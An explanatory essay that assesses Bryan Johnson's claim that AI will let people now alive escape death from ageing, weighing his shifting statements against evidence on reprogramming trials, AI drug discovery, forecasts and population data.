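# Bryan Johnson's claim that AI will make people now alive the first generation not to die

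## What Johnson claims and what "not dying" means

Bryan Johnson is an American technology entrepreneur who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) may allow people alive today to escape death from ageing, the bodily decline that raises people's yearly risk of death as they grow older. People have long hoped for radical life extension, meaning lives far longer than the longest on record, achieved by slowing, stopping or reversing ageing. Johnson's version stands out because he believes humanity is close to building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, and that the people alive when it arrives may be the first who do not have to die. His slogan for this idea and the moral philosophy he has built around it is "Don't Die".

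Johnson, who turned 49 in 2026, made his fortune in online payments. He founded Braintree, which later acquired the payment app Venmo, and PayPal bought the combined business for $800 million in 2013, according to UnHerd. Farnam Street, a blog and podcast, also credits him with founding Kernel, which makes non-invasive brain-imaging systems, and the investment firm OS Fund. He is best known for Project Blueprint, his attempt to measure and slow his own ageing, on which he spends about $2 million a year. Blueprint grew into a business selling protein powders, supplements and olive oil. Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that he was hiring a chief executive to run it so that he could concentrate on Don't Die. A newer venture, Immortals, offers personal longevity care for between $75,000 and $1 million a year, according to *Inside Bryan Johnson's quest to make 300 the new 70* (Mills, 2026).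 Mills lists Blueprint and Immortals as separate companies, although Johnson wrote in June 2026 about renaming his company. Either way, he has something to sell to people who find the claim persuasive. He told Mills that he started the business to help people and has "very complicated emotions" about it.

### The claim in his own words

Johnson has made some form of the claim since at least 2023, but its strength has varied considerably. At a Fortune conference in July 2023 he made no forecast. Thompson Payton (2023), in *Bryan Johnson, the tech CEO spending millions to be 18 again*, recorded four principles that Johnson called the only items on humanity's to-do list: don't die, don't kill each other, don't destroy the planet, and "don't underestimate aligning with AI". Johnson has since reversed the last principle. The description of his own show, *Bryan Johnson Podcast*, gives it as "Align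 AI with Don't Die", so AI is now supposed to adopt the human aim. In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue the aims people intend it to have.

When Johnson talks about the future, he often describes a possibility. In an undated interview with Longevity Investors, he said that death was inevitable for every earlier human, but that for the first time "there is a chance" it may not be for people alive now. This is a modest claim, because death could stop being inevitable and still happen to everyone.

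He was much bolder in January 2025, in a conversation with the journalist Bari Weiss that The Free Press published as *How Not to Die in 2025*. Weiss asked whether he thought he was going to die, and he answered "No." When pressed on whether he would live forever, he was less definite, saying "Forever is not a concept the human mind can contemplate." He was sure that people would be able to extend life radically. On whether this would happen within his own life expectancy, which he put at 80 to 90, he talked instead about the species, which he expected to "either survive or die" well before then. Yet earlier in the same conversation he had called not dying "technically, potentially possible", and he granted that the treatments he had in mind were not yet available as clinical therapies.

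Johnson has both denied and said that he is pursuing immortality. *Bryan Johnson vs the death defenders* (Stewart, 2025), a hostile essay from July 2025, quotes Johnson's book *Zeroism*: "I have never said that I am pursuing immortality." In the book, Johnson writes that death "may no longer be inevitable", which Stewart considers only minutely different. In November 2025 Johnson repeated the denial on the technology podcast Bankless, saying that Don't Die is "not an effort to create immortality" (*Bryan Johnson*, 2025). About a month later he posted on X: "I'm going to try and achieve immortality by 2039."

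That post turned the claim into a target for 2039. *Tech CEO Bryan Johnson says he'll make humans immortal by 2039* (Royle, 2025) reports that Johnson called the date "reasonable", chiefly because of the pace of AI-driven research, but conceded that he and his team "currently do not know" how anyone will meet it. *Biohacker says humans could beat aging* (Ynetnews) includes longer extracts, with a qualification that most of the headlines left out. Johnson wrote that immortality "would certainly be cool", but that his "real (secret) objective" was to "focus our collective attention on a positive goal". A target can focus attention in this way even if nobody meets it.

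Johnson made the claim most plainly in 2026, when he said on a podcast by the investment firm ARK Invest that "we are the first generation who won't die". The quote is from an undated transcript extract, CEOInterviews' *Bryan Johnson on longevity*; the site's profile of Johnson places an ARK episode in June 2026. He had been more cautious just before, saying that this is the first moment in the history of the species when something, evidently the certainty of death, "may no longer be true". In a post about Immortals, also in June, he offered something closer to a definition, saying the aim is that people should no longer expect to die of natural causes.

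He has since expressed doubts, though they may not be sincere. *Is longevity dead?* (Pitcher, 2026) quotes a post from the end of July: "wonder if i've taken this whole longevity thing too far". By October he was telling Mills that the species was "transitioning to 'Don't Die'".

Johnson has made both the strong and weak forms of the claim throughout, depending on the question, so it would be wrong to say that he has grown steadily more confident. He partly explained this to Mills, describing his online presence as "performance art" and saying that "no one cares" if he talks about longer lifespans in scientific terms. This is a reason to treat the hedged version as his considered view and the slogan as a way to get attention for it. But the slogan is what most people hear, and he repeats it himself, so it seems fair to ask what would have to happen for it to be true.

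### Three meanings of "not dying"

Taken literally, not dying means living forever. Johnson sometimes accepts this reading (the answer "No" to Weiss, the 2039 post) and sometimes rejects it. In one undated case he contradicted it. NDTV's *Anti-Ageing Influencer Bryan Johnson Predicts He Will Die* reported his forecast that he would die in the most "ironic way". He was presumably joking, but the forecast points to a real gap in the literal reading, since nobody has proposed a medicine that prevents fatal accidents.

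Johnson's June 2026 definition, no longer expecting to die of natural causes, is much easier to meet. People would still die in accidents, wars and murders, but their risk of death would no longer climb every year until it became overwhelming. The term "natural causes" is a little loose, because doctors also apply it to a fatal infection in a healthy 20-year-old, and ending ageing would not end infections. Still, the basic meaning is clear enough, and this is the only one of his definitions that medicine could conceivably satisfy.

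His December 2025 post contains what may be a yardstick for it: "One year of time passes and I remain the same biological age." Biological age is an estimate of how old a body seems, worked out from biomarkers, which are measurable signs such as blood values that researchers use in place of outcomes like illness or death. The sentence is ambiguous. It could define the goal, which is how a set of anonymous online notes, *Immortality by 2039*, understands it, or it could be a boast about the year just gone. The first reading makes better sense. Royle reports that Johnson already claims not to have aged biologically in six years, and if that were all he meant by immortality he would have no need of another 13 years to reach it. (The same post admits to hearing loss that his team cannot fix.)

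In another sense of "not dying", almost everyone agrees with Johnson. "Nobody wants to die right now," he told Bankless, adding that he did not mean 20, 50 or 100 years from now. He says this is the one want all human beings share, and so a basis for a common morality while AI makes everything else uncertain. Asked whether he meant the individual's existence or humanity's, he said a combination of both. He leaned towards humanity in a CNN interview with the journalist Kara Swisher. Rude Vulture's *Longevity Guru Bryan Johnson Argues That Religion, Reincarnation, And Heaven Are Merely* [commercial products] reports that he called Don't Die "literally a Homo sapien endeavor" and distinguished it from a quest for personal immortality.

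Relying on this has two problems. First, wanting not to die right now is different from predicting that you won't die. Earlier generations wanted the same thing and still died. Second, a species can survive even though all its members die, as ours has so far. If Don't Die means that humanity should not wipe itself out, it is a sensible aim, but it has no bearing on whether anyone now alive will still be alive in 2150.

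Johnson argues that wanting to live tomorrow amounts to wanting to live forever. He looks forward to tomorrow, and when it comes he will look forward to the day after, so he concludes that "living for tomorrow and living forever are identical concepts". The argument has some force against people who say an endless life would bore them, because they would have to name the day on which they would like to stop. But it does not show that the two are identical. Someone may want each next day as long as health and friends last, without having any wish about the ten-thousandth year, and some gravely ill people do not want tomorrow at all. One of the Bankless hosts worried that refusing to make room for the next generation is selfish. Johnson replied that Don't Die is "entirely for everybody" and that no one person could achieve it alone. This reply addresses the charge of selfishness better than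 the concern about making room.

### Longevity escape velocity

The definition about natural causes is similar to the concept of longevity escape velocity in the longevity literature. This is the point at which medicine adds more than one year per calendar year to remaining life expectancy, the average number of years that people of a given age have left to live. One of the Bankless hosts raised the idea with Johnson in much these terms. The idea is attractive because it doesn't require a complete cure for ageing at the outset, only treatments that improve fast enough to keep patients alive until better ones arrive.

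Suppose a woman has 30 years left. Each calendar year uses up one of them, and medical progress gives back g years. After t years she has

30 − (1 − g) × t

years remaining, which reaches zero when t = 30/(1 − g). With no progress she has her 30 years. If g is 0.2, she has 37.5. If g is 0.5 she has 60, and if g is 0.9 she has 300. At g = 1 the store never shrinks and the formula has no answer, and above 1 the store grows. Most of the action is therefore at the top of the range: going from 0 to 0.5 buys her 30 extra years, while going from 0.5 to 0.9 buys another 240.

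The sum is a simplification. Life expectancy is an average, and people who survive a year have outlived some of the others included in it, so remaining life expectancy falls by slightly less than a year per birthday even without medical progress. The sum also keeps g fixed, but g will change over the decades, and each person's outcome depends on whether it reaches 1 before their remaining years run out. Suppose g is 0.2 until the start of 2039, 12 years from now, and then jumps to 1. By then everyone has lost 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 years. The woman with 30 years left still has 20.4, and that number stops falling. A man with 8 years left runs out after 10 years, two years before the jump. Under these assumptions, the dividing line is 9.6 years of remaining life, which in a rich country means, very roughly, people now in their early eighties.

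### Why ending ageing would not end death

Even those who got across the line would not live forever. Johnson told Weiss that his team wants to bring his whole body to the age of 18. Even if they succeeded completely, and everyone else got the same result, people would still die, as eighteen-year-olds do now. Stewart points out that the leading cause of death for Americans in their forties is unintentional injury, such as car accidents and falls, and a younger body offers limited protection in a collision with a lorry.

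If the yearly risk of death stays constant at r, the share of a population still alive after t years is (1 − r) to the power t. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, roughly that of a young American adult, half the population would be dead after about 693 years. The table repeats the calculation for a higher risk, close to that of an American aged 50, and for one far lower than any society has achieved.

| Constant yearly risk of death | Half have died within | Still alive after 1,000 years |
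|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250 | 173 years | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 years | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 years | 90% |

These lives would be extraordinarily long by present standards, but they would still be finite, because any constant yearly risk of death above zero makes death certain eventually. For a person to have any real chance of living forever, the yearly risk would have to keep falling, fast enough that the sum of all future risks was finite. Achieving that would depend on engineering, politics and eventually astronomy as much as on medicine. Taken literally, Johnson's slogan is therefore wrong even if his biology is right, and the serious question is about death from ageing.

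### Which people are meant

"We are the first generation" leaves open who "we" are. If Johnson means everyone now alive, the claim is already false. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects* puts deaths at about 62 million a year in a world of some 8.3 billion people. At that rate, about 744 million people would die in the 12 years before 2039, or one in eleven. Counting only people alive today lowers that figure, because some of those who die will be children not yet born, but annual deaths are also rising as populations age. A reasonable estimate is 700 to 800 million.

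This count rests on the most generous assumption available, that a full remedy for ageing appears on the first day of 2039 and reaches everyone on earth the same day. Each week of delay in distribution adds more than a million deaths, though not all of them from ageing.

Johnson's own wording elsewhere is narrower. He has written that "some of us" will live forever, which is compatible with hundreds of millions of deaths before the date and billions after it. This fits poorly with his assurance to Bankless that the project is for everybody. "Some of us" could mean the young, who have the most time to wait, but it could equally mean the rich. When Swisher raised the gap between his spending and other people's means, he answered that "even those in poverty can go to bed on time". This is true, and good advice, but sleep has not yet enabled anyone to reach escape velocity. If the decisive treatments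 turn out to be expensive, belonging to the first generation not to die will depend on what people can afford as well as when they were born.

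## Why Johnson thinks AI can defeat ageing

In his June 2026 post about Immortals, Johnson explained why he expects a way to stop ageing to be found. He argued that nature already reverses ageing, that AI can cope with the biological complexity that has kept people from doing the same, and that the early signs are encouraging. The first premise is largely true, the second is partly a forecast, and the third rests on the cases of one person and one dog with cancer.

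### What nature can do

Johnson had already made the first point in December 2025, when, according to Ynetnews, he called ageing "a biological engineering problem that evolution has cracked multiple times", unlike faster-than-light travel, which would be a problem of physics. He gave three animals as examples. The hydra, a small freshwater creature, constantly renews its body and seems not to age. The "immortal jellyfish", *Turritopsis dohrnii*, can turn its adult body back into a polyp, its juvenile stage, and grow up again. Lobsters make a very active form of telomerase, an enzyme that maintains the protective ends of chromosomes. He wrote that "we need to port the software to humans".

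A form of age reversal already happens in human reproduction. A woman's eggs are as old as she is, yet her baby starts life young. Early in development, the embryo erases and rewrites much of its epigenome, the chemical marks on and around DNA that control which genes a cell uses. In 2021 Csaba Kerepesi, Vadim Gladyshev and colleagues estimated the biological age of mouse embryos from these marks and found that it fell early in development before rising.

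Old cells can therefore give rise to young ones, but none of these examples shows that an old animal with a complex brain can become young and remain the same individual. The embryo is a new individual, and its parents go on ageing. The jellyfish dismantles its adult body to make the polyp, and a person who did the same would lose their brain and memories. The hydra has no brain. Lobsters do die, some of them from the effort of shedding ever larger shells. Their enzyme, telomerase, also has a drawback for humans, because most human cancers switch it on to keep dividing.

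### Partial reprogramming

A better model for medicine dates from 2006, when the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka switched on four genes in adult mouse cells and turned them into stem cells, which can become any type of cell in the body. The work earned a Nobel Prize in 2012 (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). Turning a patient's cells fully into stem cells would not help, because a heart cell that has become a stem cell no longer beats. In partial reprogramming, researchers therefore switch the genes on only briefly, hoping that old cells will behave like younger ones while remaining the same type of cell.

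*Inside the scientific quest to reverse human aging* (Reynolds, 2026) traces the excitement to a 2016 experiment at the Salk Institute in San Diego on mice with a form of progeria, a condition that causes premature ageing. Such mice die at about seven months, while ordinary laboratory mice live about two years. Switching on the four genes for two days a week made the progeria mice live roughly 30% longer. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that in 2020 the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair's laboratory and its collaborators used only three of the genes to reverse vision loss in aged mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Genetic Literacy Project's *Longevity* reports that scientists have also made skin cells from 90-year-olds young again in a dish.

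These results are striking but some way from a cure for ageing. Progeria may differ from ordinary ageing in ways that make it easier to treat, and restoring an eye doesn't extend lifespan.

### Why rejuvenation can cause cancer

Johnson concedes that the therapies are "buggy" and that "sometimes they mistakenly cause cancer". The cancer risk will be hard to remove because it comes from the same process as the benefit. An adult cell's identity includes limits on when it may divide. Reprogramming loosens that identity, and a cell that reverts too far may multiply like an embryonic cell, without an embryo around it to direct its growth. Mice whose cells revert completely can develop teratomas, which are tumours containing a mix of tissues. The physician John Griffin explains in *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (2026) that Sinclair's laboratory dropped c-Myc, one of Yamanaka's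 four genes, because of its close links to cancer.

Dropping c-Myc reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Cells respond at different speeds, so a dose that suits one cell may be too much for its neighbour. Even if only one in a billion cells turned dangerous, a whole-body treatment that reached a trillion cells would leave the patient with 1,000 possible tumours. The immune system might destroy most of them, but one that survived could be fatal.

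### The first trial in people

Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, began the first human trial of partial reprogramming in 2026. Its treatment, ER-100, uses a virus to carry the three genes into nerve cells in the eye. The genes switch on only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes the first injection, in April, into the left eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma. Matt Kaeberlein, who co-founded the longevity medicine company Optispan, told Ledford that the eye is probably a good place to start because side effects there are less likely to be life-threatening. He still considers the potential for "catastrophic side effects" high.

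The company presented its first results in October. According to Life Biosciences' *Pipeline*, three glaucoma patients received the lowest dose and took the antibiotic for 56 days. None had a serious adverse event, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose. Two of the three did better on a standard test that measures the faintest light a person can detect at many points across the field of vision. For both patients, at least 28% of the points improved by more than 4 decibels, meaning they could detect lights there about 2.5 times dimmer than before.

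That would be a substantial gain in a disease where doctors can usually only slow the damage. But Griffin calls such findings "a signal worth watching, not a result", which seems right. The trial had no untreated group for comparison, everyone knew who was receiving the drug, and scores on this test fluctuate and can rise with practice. The company also took its measurements at the end of the antibiotic course, so they do not show whether the gain lasts after the genes are switched off.

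The trial's main purpose was to test safety, but three patients can show very little about that either. Even if the chance of a serious reaction were 63%, a group of three would have none about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). A cancer might also take years to appear. The investigators plan to follow participants for up to five years, according to Veeva's *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma*. Axios' *Longevity medicine's do-or-die moment* (2026) calls safe reprogramming a prerequisite for any future claim to slow or reverse ageing, and the field has not yet met it.

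Johnson needs a treatment for the whole body, and the evidence for one is even weaker. Sinclair is working on SL-100, an oral mixture of undisclosed chemicals. Griffin reports that it raised average lifespan by 25% in mice bred to age very fast, but that the 15.4% gain in median lifespan was not statistically significant in a small study that was still running. Another Harvard group gave mice a different chemical mixture and found that it either did nothing or was toxic, depending on the dose.

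### Can AI handle the complexity?

Nobody knows which genes to switch on, in which cells, for how long and at what dose. There are too many combinations for people to try them all, and Johnson expects AI to find the ones that work. "AI is morphing from assistant to scientist," he wrote in the December post. He argued that AI and better biomarkers would together create a "closed-loop system" in which AI proposes a treatment, measurements show what it did, and AI proposes a better one. He said he was having thousands of "organ clones" built from his own biology in a dish, so that he could try drugs on them before taking any himself.

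The best precedent is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2. Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids that fold into intricate shapes, which largely determine what the proteins do. Working out a single shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In an international contest in 2020, AlphaFold2 predicted shapes from amino-acid sequences with a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is considered comparable to a laboratory measurement. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists had worked on this problem for half a century, so Johnson's belief that AI can solve biological problems that people can't is reasonable.

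Even if a protein's shape shows a chemist where a drug could attach, it doesn't show whether attaching there would help anybody. Researchers must still pick the right protein, find a molecule that reaches the right tissue without doing harm elsewhere, and test it in patients. AlphaFold2 also had advantages that ageing research lacks. DeepMind trained it on well over 100,000 shapes that scientists had already measured, and the contest's organisers could check its answers against known shapes. There is no comparable set of rejuvenated people for an AI to learn from, and the result that matters, whether patients live longer, takes decades to arrive. A much more intelligent system would design better experiments and waste fewer, but somebody would still have to run them.

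AI has had success with drugs. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a target, the protein TNIK, and to design a molecule against it, rentosertib. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. In a randomised trial that Insilico and its collaborators reported in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients in China took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on the placebo. With groups this small the uncertainty is large, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (10.9 to 185.9 for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo).

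Rentosertib also offers an early test of Johnson's closed loop. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports that six "clocks" that estimate biological age from proteins gave younger readings in the trial. The drug may slow ageing, but lung disease can itself change the proteins in a patient's blood, so treating the disease could make the blood look younger while the rest of the body aged as before. Garth considers separating these two effects the main remaining problem. An AI guided by such clocks might learn to improve their readings without lengthening anyone's life.

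Results for other drugs have been mixed. Recursion, another company that uses AI to look for medicines, tested its drug REC-994 in 62 people with a disorder of the brain's blood vessels. It abandoned the drug in May 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early hints of benefit. In December 2025, Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill discovered with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, had succeeded in two late-stage trials. These drugs are for particular diseases, and their record supports the view that AI can help to make such medicines, but not that it can defeat ageing.

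The work closest to Johnson's claim came from OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company. In August 2025 they reported that a specialised AI model had redesigned two of the four proteins made by Yamanaka's genes. In laboratory cells the new versions produced more than 50 times as much of certain stem-cell markers as the natural proteins did, and the cells also showed signs of better DNA repair. (The two companies are not strangers: National Geographic notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invested in Retro.)

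The protein design is impressive, and it suggests that AI could improve reprogramming itself. But stem-cell markers show that a cell is moving back towards the embryonic state, which carries a risk of cancer. Pushing cells harder in that direction helps to grow replacement cells in a dish, but the harder task in a living person is to stop the process in time, which the experiment did not test.

### The two cancer cases

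As evidence that this is starting to work, Johnson points to two people who used AI to help treat cancer. Sid Sijbrandij, who co-founded the software company GitLab, developed a bone cancer in his spine. When it returned after standard treatment, he assembled his own team, had the tumour analysed in detail and tried several experimental therapies. The cancer went into remission. Paul Conyngham, an Australian technology entrepreneur, used AI tools to help plan a personalised vaccine for his dog Rosie, which university scientists then made. Rosie received it along with another immunotherapy, and her tumour shrank by about three quarters.

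Both stories are encouraging. They show that a determined person can now work through medical data that would once have required a large institution, and use it to get a tailor-made treatment. This matters a great deal to a patient with no standard options left.

Neither case shows which treatment worked. Rosie's tumour might have shrunk because of the vaccine, the other immunotherapy or both, and mast cell tumours like hers sometimes swell and shrink without treatment. Sijbrandij had so many treatments that separating their effects is even harder. AI's contribution is harder still to judge, because nobody knows how either patient would have done with the same doctors and no AI. There is also a selection effect, because owners whose dogs died after a home-designed vaccine are less likely to make the news. Controlled trials are designed to address these problems.

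Even if AI deserved all the credit, treating cancer is a different task from stopping ageing. A cancer drug has to kill cells that differ from their neighbours, and a scan can show within weeks whether it is working. A remedy for ageing would have to repair nearly every tissue while keeping the cells alive and performing their normal functions, and no scan can confirm that it has done so. Curing cancer would also bring Johnson little closer to his goal, since demographers have estimated that eliminating it would add only about three years to average life expectancy.

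### Would younger cells be enough?

Some biologists reject the whole project. According to Nautilus' *The Longevity Skeptic* (2023), Charles Brenner, a biochemist at City of Hope, a medical centre in Los Angeles, told an investors' conference in 2022 that ageing cannot be stopped and that longevity genes will not keep people young. He regards ageing as fundamental. His view is a useful warning against exaggerated claims about treatments, but it seems too strong as a claim about what is possible. The hydra apparently doesn't age, so ageing cannot be a requirement of all life, although it may be one for an animal built like a human.

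Brenner's more specific criticism is of the evidence for Sinclair's theory that ageing is largely a loss of information in the epigenome. On this theory, the DNA stays mostly intact, but cells gradually lose the information about which genes to use. Sinclair's laboratory argued for this in a *Cell* paper, using mice that it had made to age faster and then treated by reprogramming. Brenner and a colleague, James Timmons, challenged the paper, which has since been corrected but not retracted. The Niche's *Perspectives as Charles Brenner challenges David Sinclair on longevity claims* (2025) supports their decision to raise questions and describes the original work as interesting but speculative. The theory may still be right, but if lost information is only one of several causes of ageing, restoring it will leave the others in place.

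Some people who also want to defeat ageing raise an objection of this kind. The SENS programme aims to repair the damage of ageing piece by piece, and its article *SENSible Question* points out that some of this damage lies outside cells. Clumps of misfolded protein, called amyloid, build up between cells, and one form withers the connections between nerve cells in the brain. A reprogrammed cell would be younger but would still face "these same assaults". Reprogramming also does not correct mutations, because it changes how a cell uses its DNA rather than the sequence itself, and it cannot rejuvenate cells that have already died.

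Supporters of reprogramming reasonably reply that young bodies already deal with much of this damage, so younger cells might clear debris and repair tissue better than old ones. Life Biosciences also argues that its method works beyond the eye, since it improved signs of liver disease in mice, and the liver's fast-dividing cells are very unlike nerve cells. If that held up in people, it would support the idea of a common mechanism. For now, the company's ambitions are much narrower than Johnson's. Its chief scientific officer, Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, told Ledford that it is taking on "one age-related disease at a time" and is not yet trying to rejuvenate the whole body.

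## Whether it could happen in time for people now alive

Johnson's claim requires AI to defeat ageing within the lifetimes of people now alive. He has given different timescales for this. In April 2025 he said that solving ageing would take decades. In December he called 2039, then 14 years away, a reasonable target. In October 2026 he believed that living another 30 years could let him see AI cure his autoimmune disease and slow or reverse his ageing, according to *This "Don't Die" guy has his limits for AI* (Mills, 2026).

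As forecasts, these conflict, because fourteen years is not "decades" and 30 years would take him to 2056. They are consistent if 2039 is an ambition and the 30 years allow for missing it, in which case nobody should plan around 2039. That reading would fit his admission that nobody knows how to meet the date.

The gap matters a great deal for who would survive. If medicine adds 0.2 years of life expectancy per calendar year until escape velocity arrives, as assumed earlier, a 30-year wait, until late 2056, would use up 24 years of everyone's remaining life expectancy, compared with 9.6 years for a 12-year wait, until the start of 2039. In a rich country, the longer wait would lower the age below which people could typically expect to survive until then from the early eighties to about 60. At current rates, nearly 1.9 billion people would die during those 30 years. Johnson would be 79 by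 then. The average American man of 49 has about 30 years left, so Johnson could well live that long even without his regimen.

### The case for speed

The best-known argument for a date this soon comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that "powerful AI" would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for weeks, direct laboratory equipment and run as millions of copies.

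Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major advance a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks these advances depend mainly on ingenuity, because the same people often make several of them and because many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of talent is the main limit, millions of virtual biologists could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts they could make them a hundred times as fast, because some experiments must wait for the results of others, and cells and animals take time to grow.

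He expects the human lifespan to double to 150, which he calls "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as he acknowledges, the earlier gain came from preventing premature deaths, mostly in childhood. A child saved from diphtheria could live as long as other adults already did, but a lifespan of 150 would exceed the longest on record by 28 years. His better evidence is that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. He adds that a lifespan of 150 might give most people now alive enough time to reach escape velocity, though there is "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible".

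Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI is likely if current trends continue for only another year or two. That would mean 2027 or 2028, a year later than he guessed in January 2025, according to Gizmodo. Adding the 5 to 10 years he allows for AI to compress a century of biology gives 2032 to 2038, so Johnson's 2039 is not absurd on Amodei's assumptions. But this helps only if a century of biology at the ordinary pace would have been enough to defeat ageing, and nobody knows whether it would.

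Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is similarly hopeful. He told *60 Minutes* in 2025 that AI might help to end all disease within about a decade. *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (Friend, 2025) describes how the longevity entrepreneur Peter Diamandis seized on Amodei's forecast as confirmation that much longer lives were close. Friend calls it the "caveated forecast" of an expert in AI but not in medicine. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who worked in biology before AI, but Friend is right that the caveats tend to get lost. Both Amodei and Hassabis also run companies that sell AI.

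Researchers on ageing have made such predictions before. In the 1990s, after scientists found a mutation that doubled a worm's lifespan, Gordon Lithgow and Simon Melov wrote their predictions on a bar napkin. Lithgow thought mammals' lifespans would double within five years, and Melov thought they would more than double. "The five- to ten-year horizon for huge breakthroughs has never gotten any closer," Melov told Friend. Eric Verdin, who heads the Buck Institute for Research on Aging in California, argues that AI may improve exponentially but that biological problems "also get exponentially harder as you go deeper". The field's history is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is a weaker argument against Amodei, because he is predicting what a new kind of researcher could do.

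### Which delays AI could remove

Drug candidates typically take seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, according to Amodei. At that pace, a treatment would have to enter the process by 2031 or 2032 to be approved by 2039. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose 2,000 people aged about 70, whose risk of dying within a year is about 2%, join a trial, and half of them receive a drug that halves this risk. Researchers would need about 90 deaths to have a 90% chance of detecting the benefit, which would take under three years. If the drug cut the risk by only a tenth, they would need about 3,800 deaths, which would take around 13 years even with 10,000 participants.

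But halving the risk of death falls far short of ending ageing. An adult's risk doubles roughly every eight years, so this drug would give 70-year-olds the risk of people aged about 62, and they might keep ageing from there. To show that ageing had stopped, researchers would have to see the risk stay level in the treated group while it doubled in the control group, which would take most of a decade.

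Amodei lists several parts of drug testing that AI might shorten. The table shows these and two others, alongside the work that would remain.

| Stage | What AI could save | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a treatment | Many failed experiments | Growing the cells and animals to test it on |
| Animal safety tests | Tests in several species, if it can predict toxic effects | Checking the predictions against real cases |
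| Choosing a dose | Trying a wide range of doses in people | Observing people on the chosen dose |
| Control group | Recruiting some untreated patients, by modelling them from existing records | Following the treated patients |
| Measuring benefit | Waiting for deaths, if a biomarker can replace them | Showing that the biomarker predicts survival |
| Late side effects | Some of the delay in spotting warning signs | Waiting to see whether cancers appear |

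A reliable biomarker of ageing would save the most time. In his 2024 essay, Amodei guessed that it might be the most important thing the field needs, provided it stayed reliable once researchers began designing treatments to improve it. The best way to validate such a marker is to show that treatments which improve it also lengthen life, but nobody has yet shown that any treatment lengthens human life by slowing ageing. AI could help by analysing blood samples from old trials, such as those of heart drugs, where researchers already know who died. But a marker that works for heart drugs might fail for reprogramming, so the first people to take a new kind of treatment would probably have to wait years to learn its effects.

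Someone who takes an effective treatment in 2035 would benefit even if it hadn't been proven to work or approved by a regulator. But without proof, it would be hard to tell that treatment apart from all the ones that do nothing or cause cancer.

AI cannot remove every delay in testing drugs. In 2015 Nir Barzilai, a geneticist at Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, took plans for a trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to the American drug regulator, the FDA. He then spent years looking for money, because no company expected to profit from such an old drug. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley's longevity biohackers are engaged in a dangerous experiment* reports that he and his colleagues are now testing whether metformin delays age-related diseases. AI might have designed the trial faster, but the delay came from a lack of money.

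### What the population data show

Gains in life expectancy have slowed overall since 1990, whereas they should be speeding up if medicine were already approaching escape velocity. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported the slowdown in *Nature Aging* in 2024, after analysing death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. They also found that deaths were bunching into a narrower range of ages. People in Hong Kong had the best odds of reaching 100, at 12.8% for women and 4.4% for men under 2019 death rates. The researchers concluded that survival to 100 is unlikely to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men anywhere this century, unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself.

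In a 2025 study in *PNAS*, José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas estimated life expectancy by year of birth instead of by calendar year. They used records from 23 high-income countries and six forecasting methods. From 1900 to 1938, each year's newborns could expect to live about five and a half months longer than those born the year before. For people born between 1939 and 2000, they forecast that this gain will shrink by between 37% and 52%, to roughly three months. They forecast that none of these generations will live to 100 on average.

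Verdin has cited a *Nature Aging* paper, apparently Olshansky's, as showing that humans are already close to a biological ceiling. The evidence for a ceiling is less clear than the evidence for a slowdown. Andrade and colleagues attribute more than half of the slowdown to smaller gains from preventing deaths before the age of five, which are now so rare in rich countries that preventing more of them would add little to life expectancy. This does not show that 90-year-olds cannot be made to live longer.

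A trend also cannot rule out a new kind of treatment. A 1925 forecast of deaths from bacterial infections would have left out penicillin. Olshansky and colleagues make an exception for slowing ageing, which is what Johnson expects AI to achieve. The figures do show that no existing treatment has had anything like this effect on a whole population. They would also be slow to reveal one that did, because many people would have to take it and live longer than expected before the averages moved.

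### Staying alive in the meantime

Johnson advises people to stay alive until the therapies arrive. This is sensible even if they never do, because the basics he recommends (sleep, exercise and a healthy diet) are worthwhile in themselves. In 2018 Yanping Li, Frank Hu and colleagues at Harvard estimated that 50-year-old Americans with five healthy habits, including not smoking, could expect to live 12 to 14 years longer than those with none. Some of that difference may come from other advantages that people with healthy habits have, and anyone who already has most of the habits will gain less.

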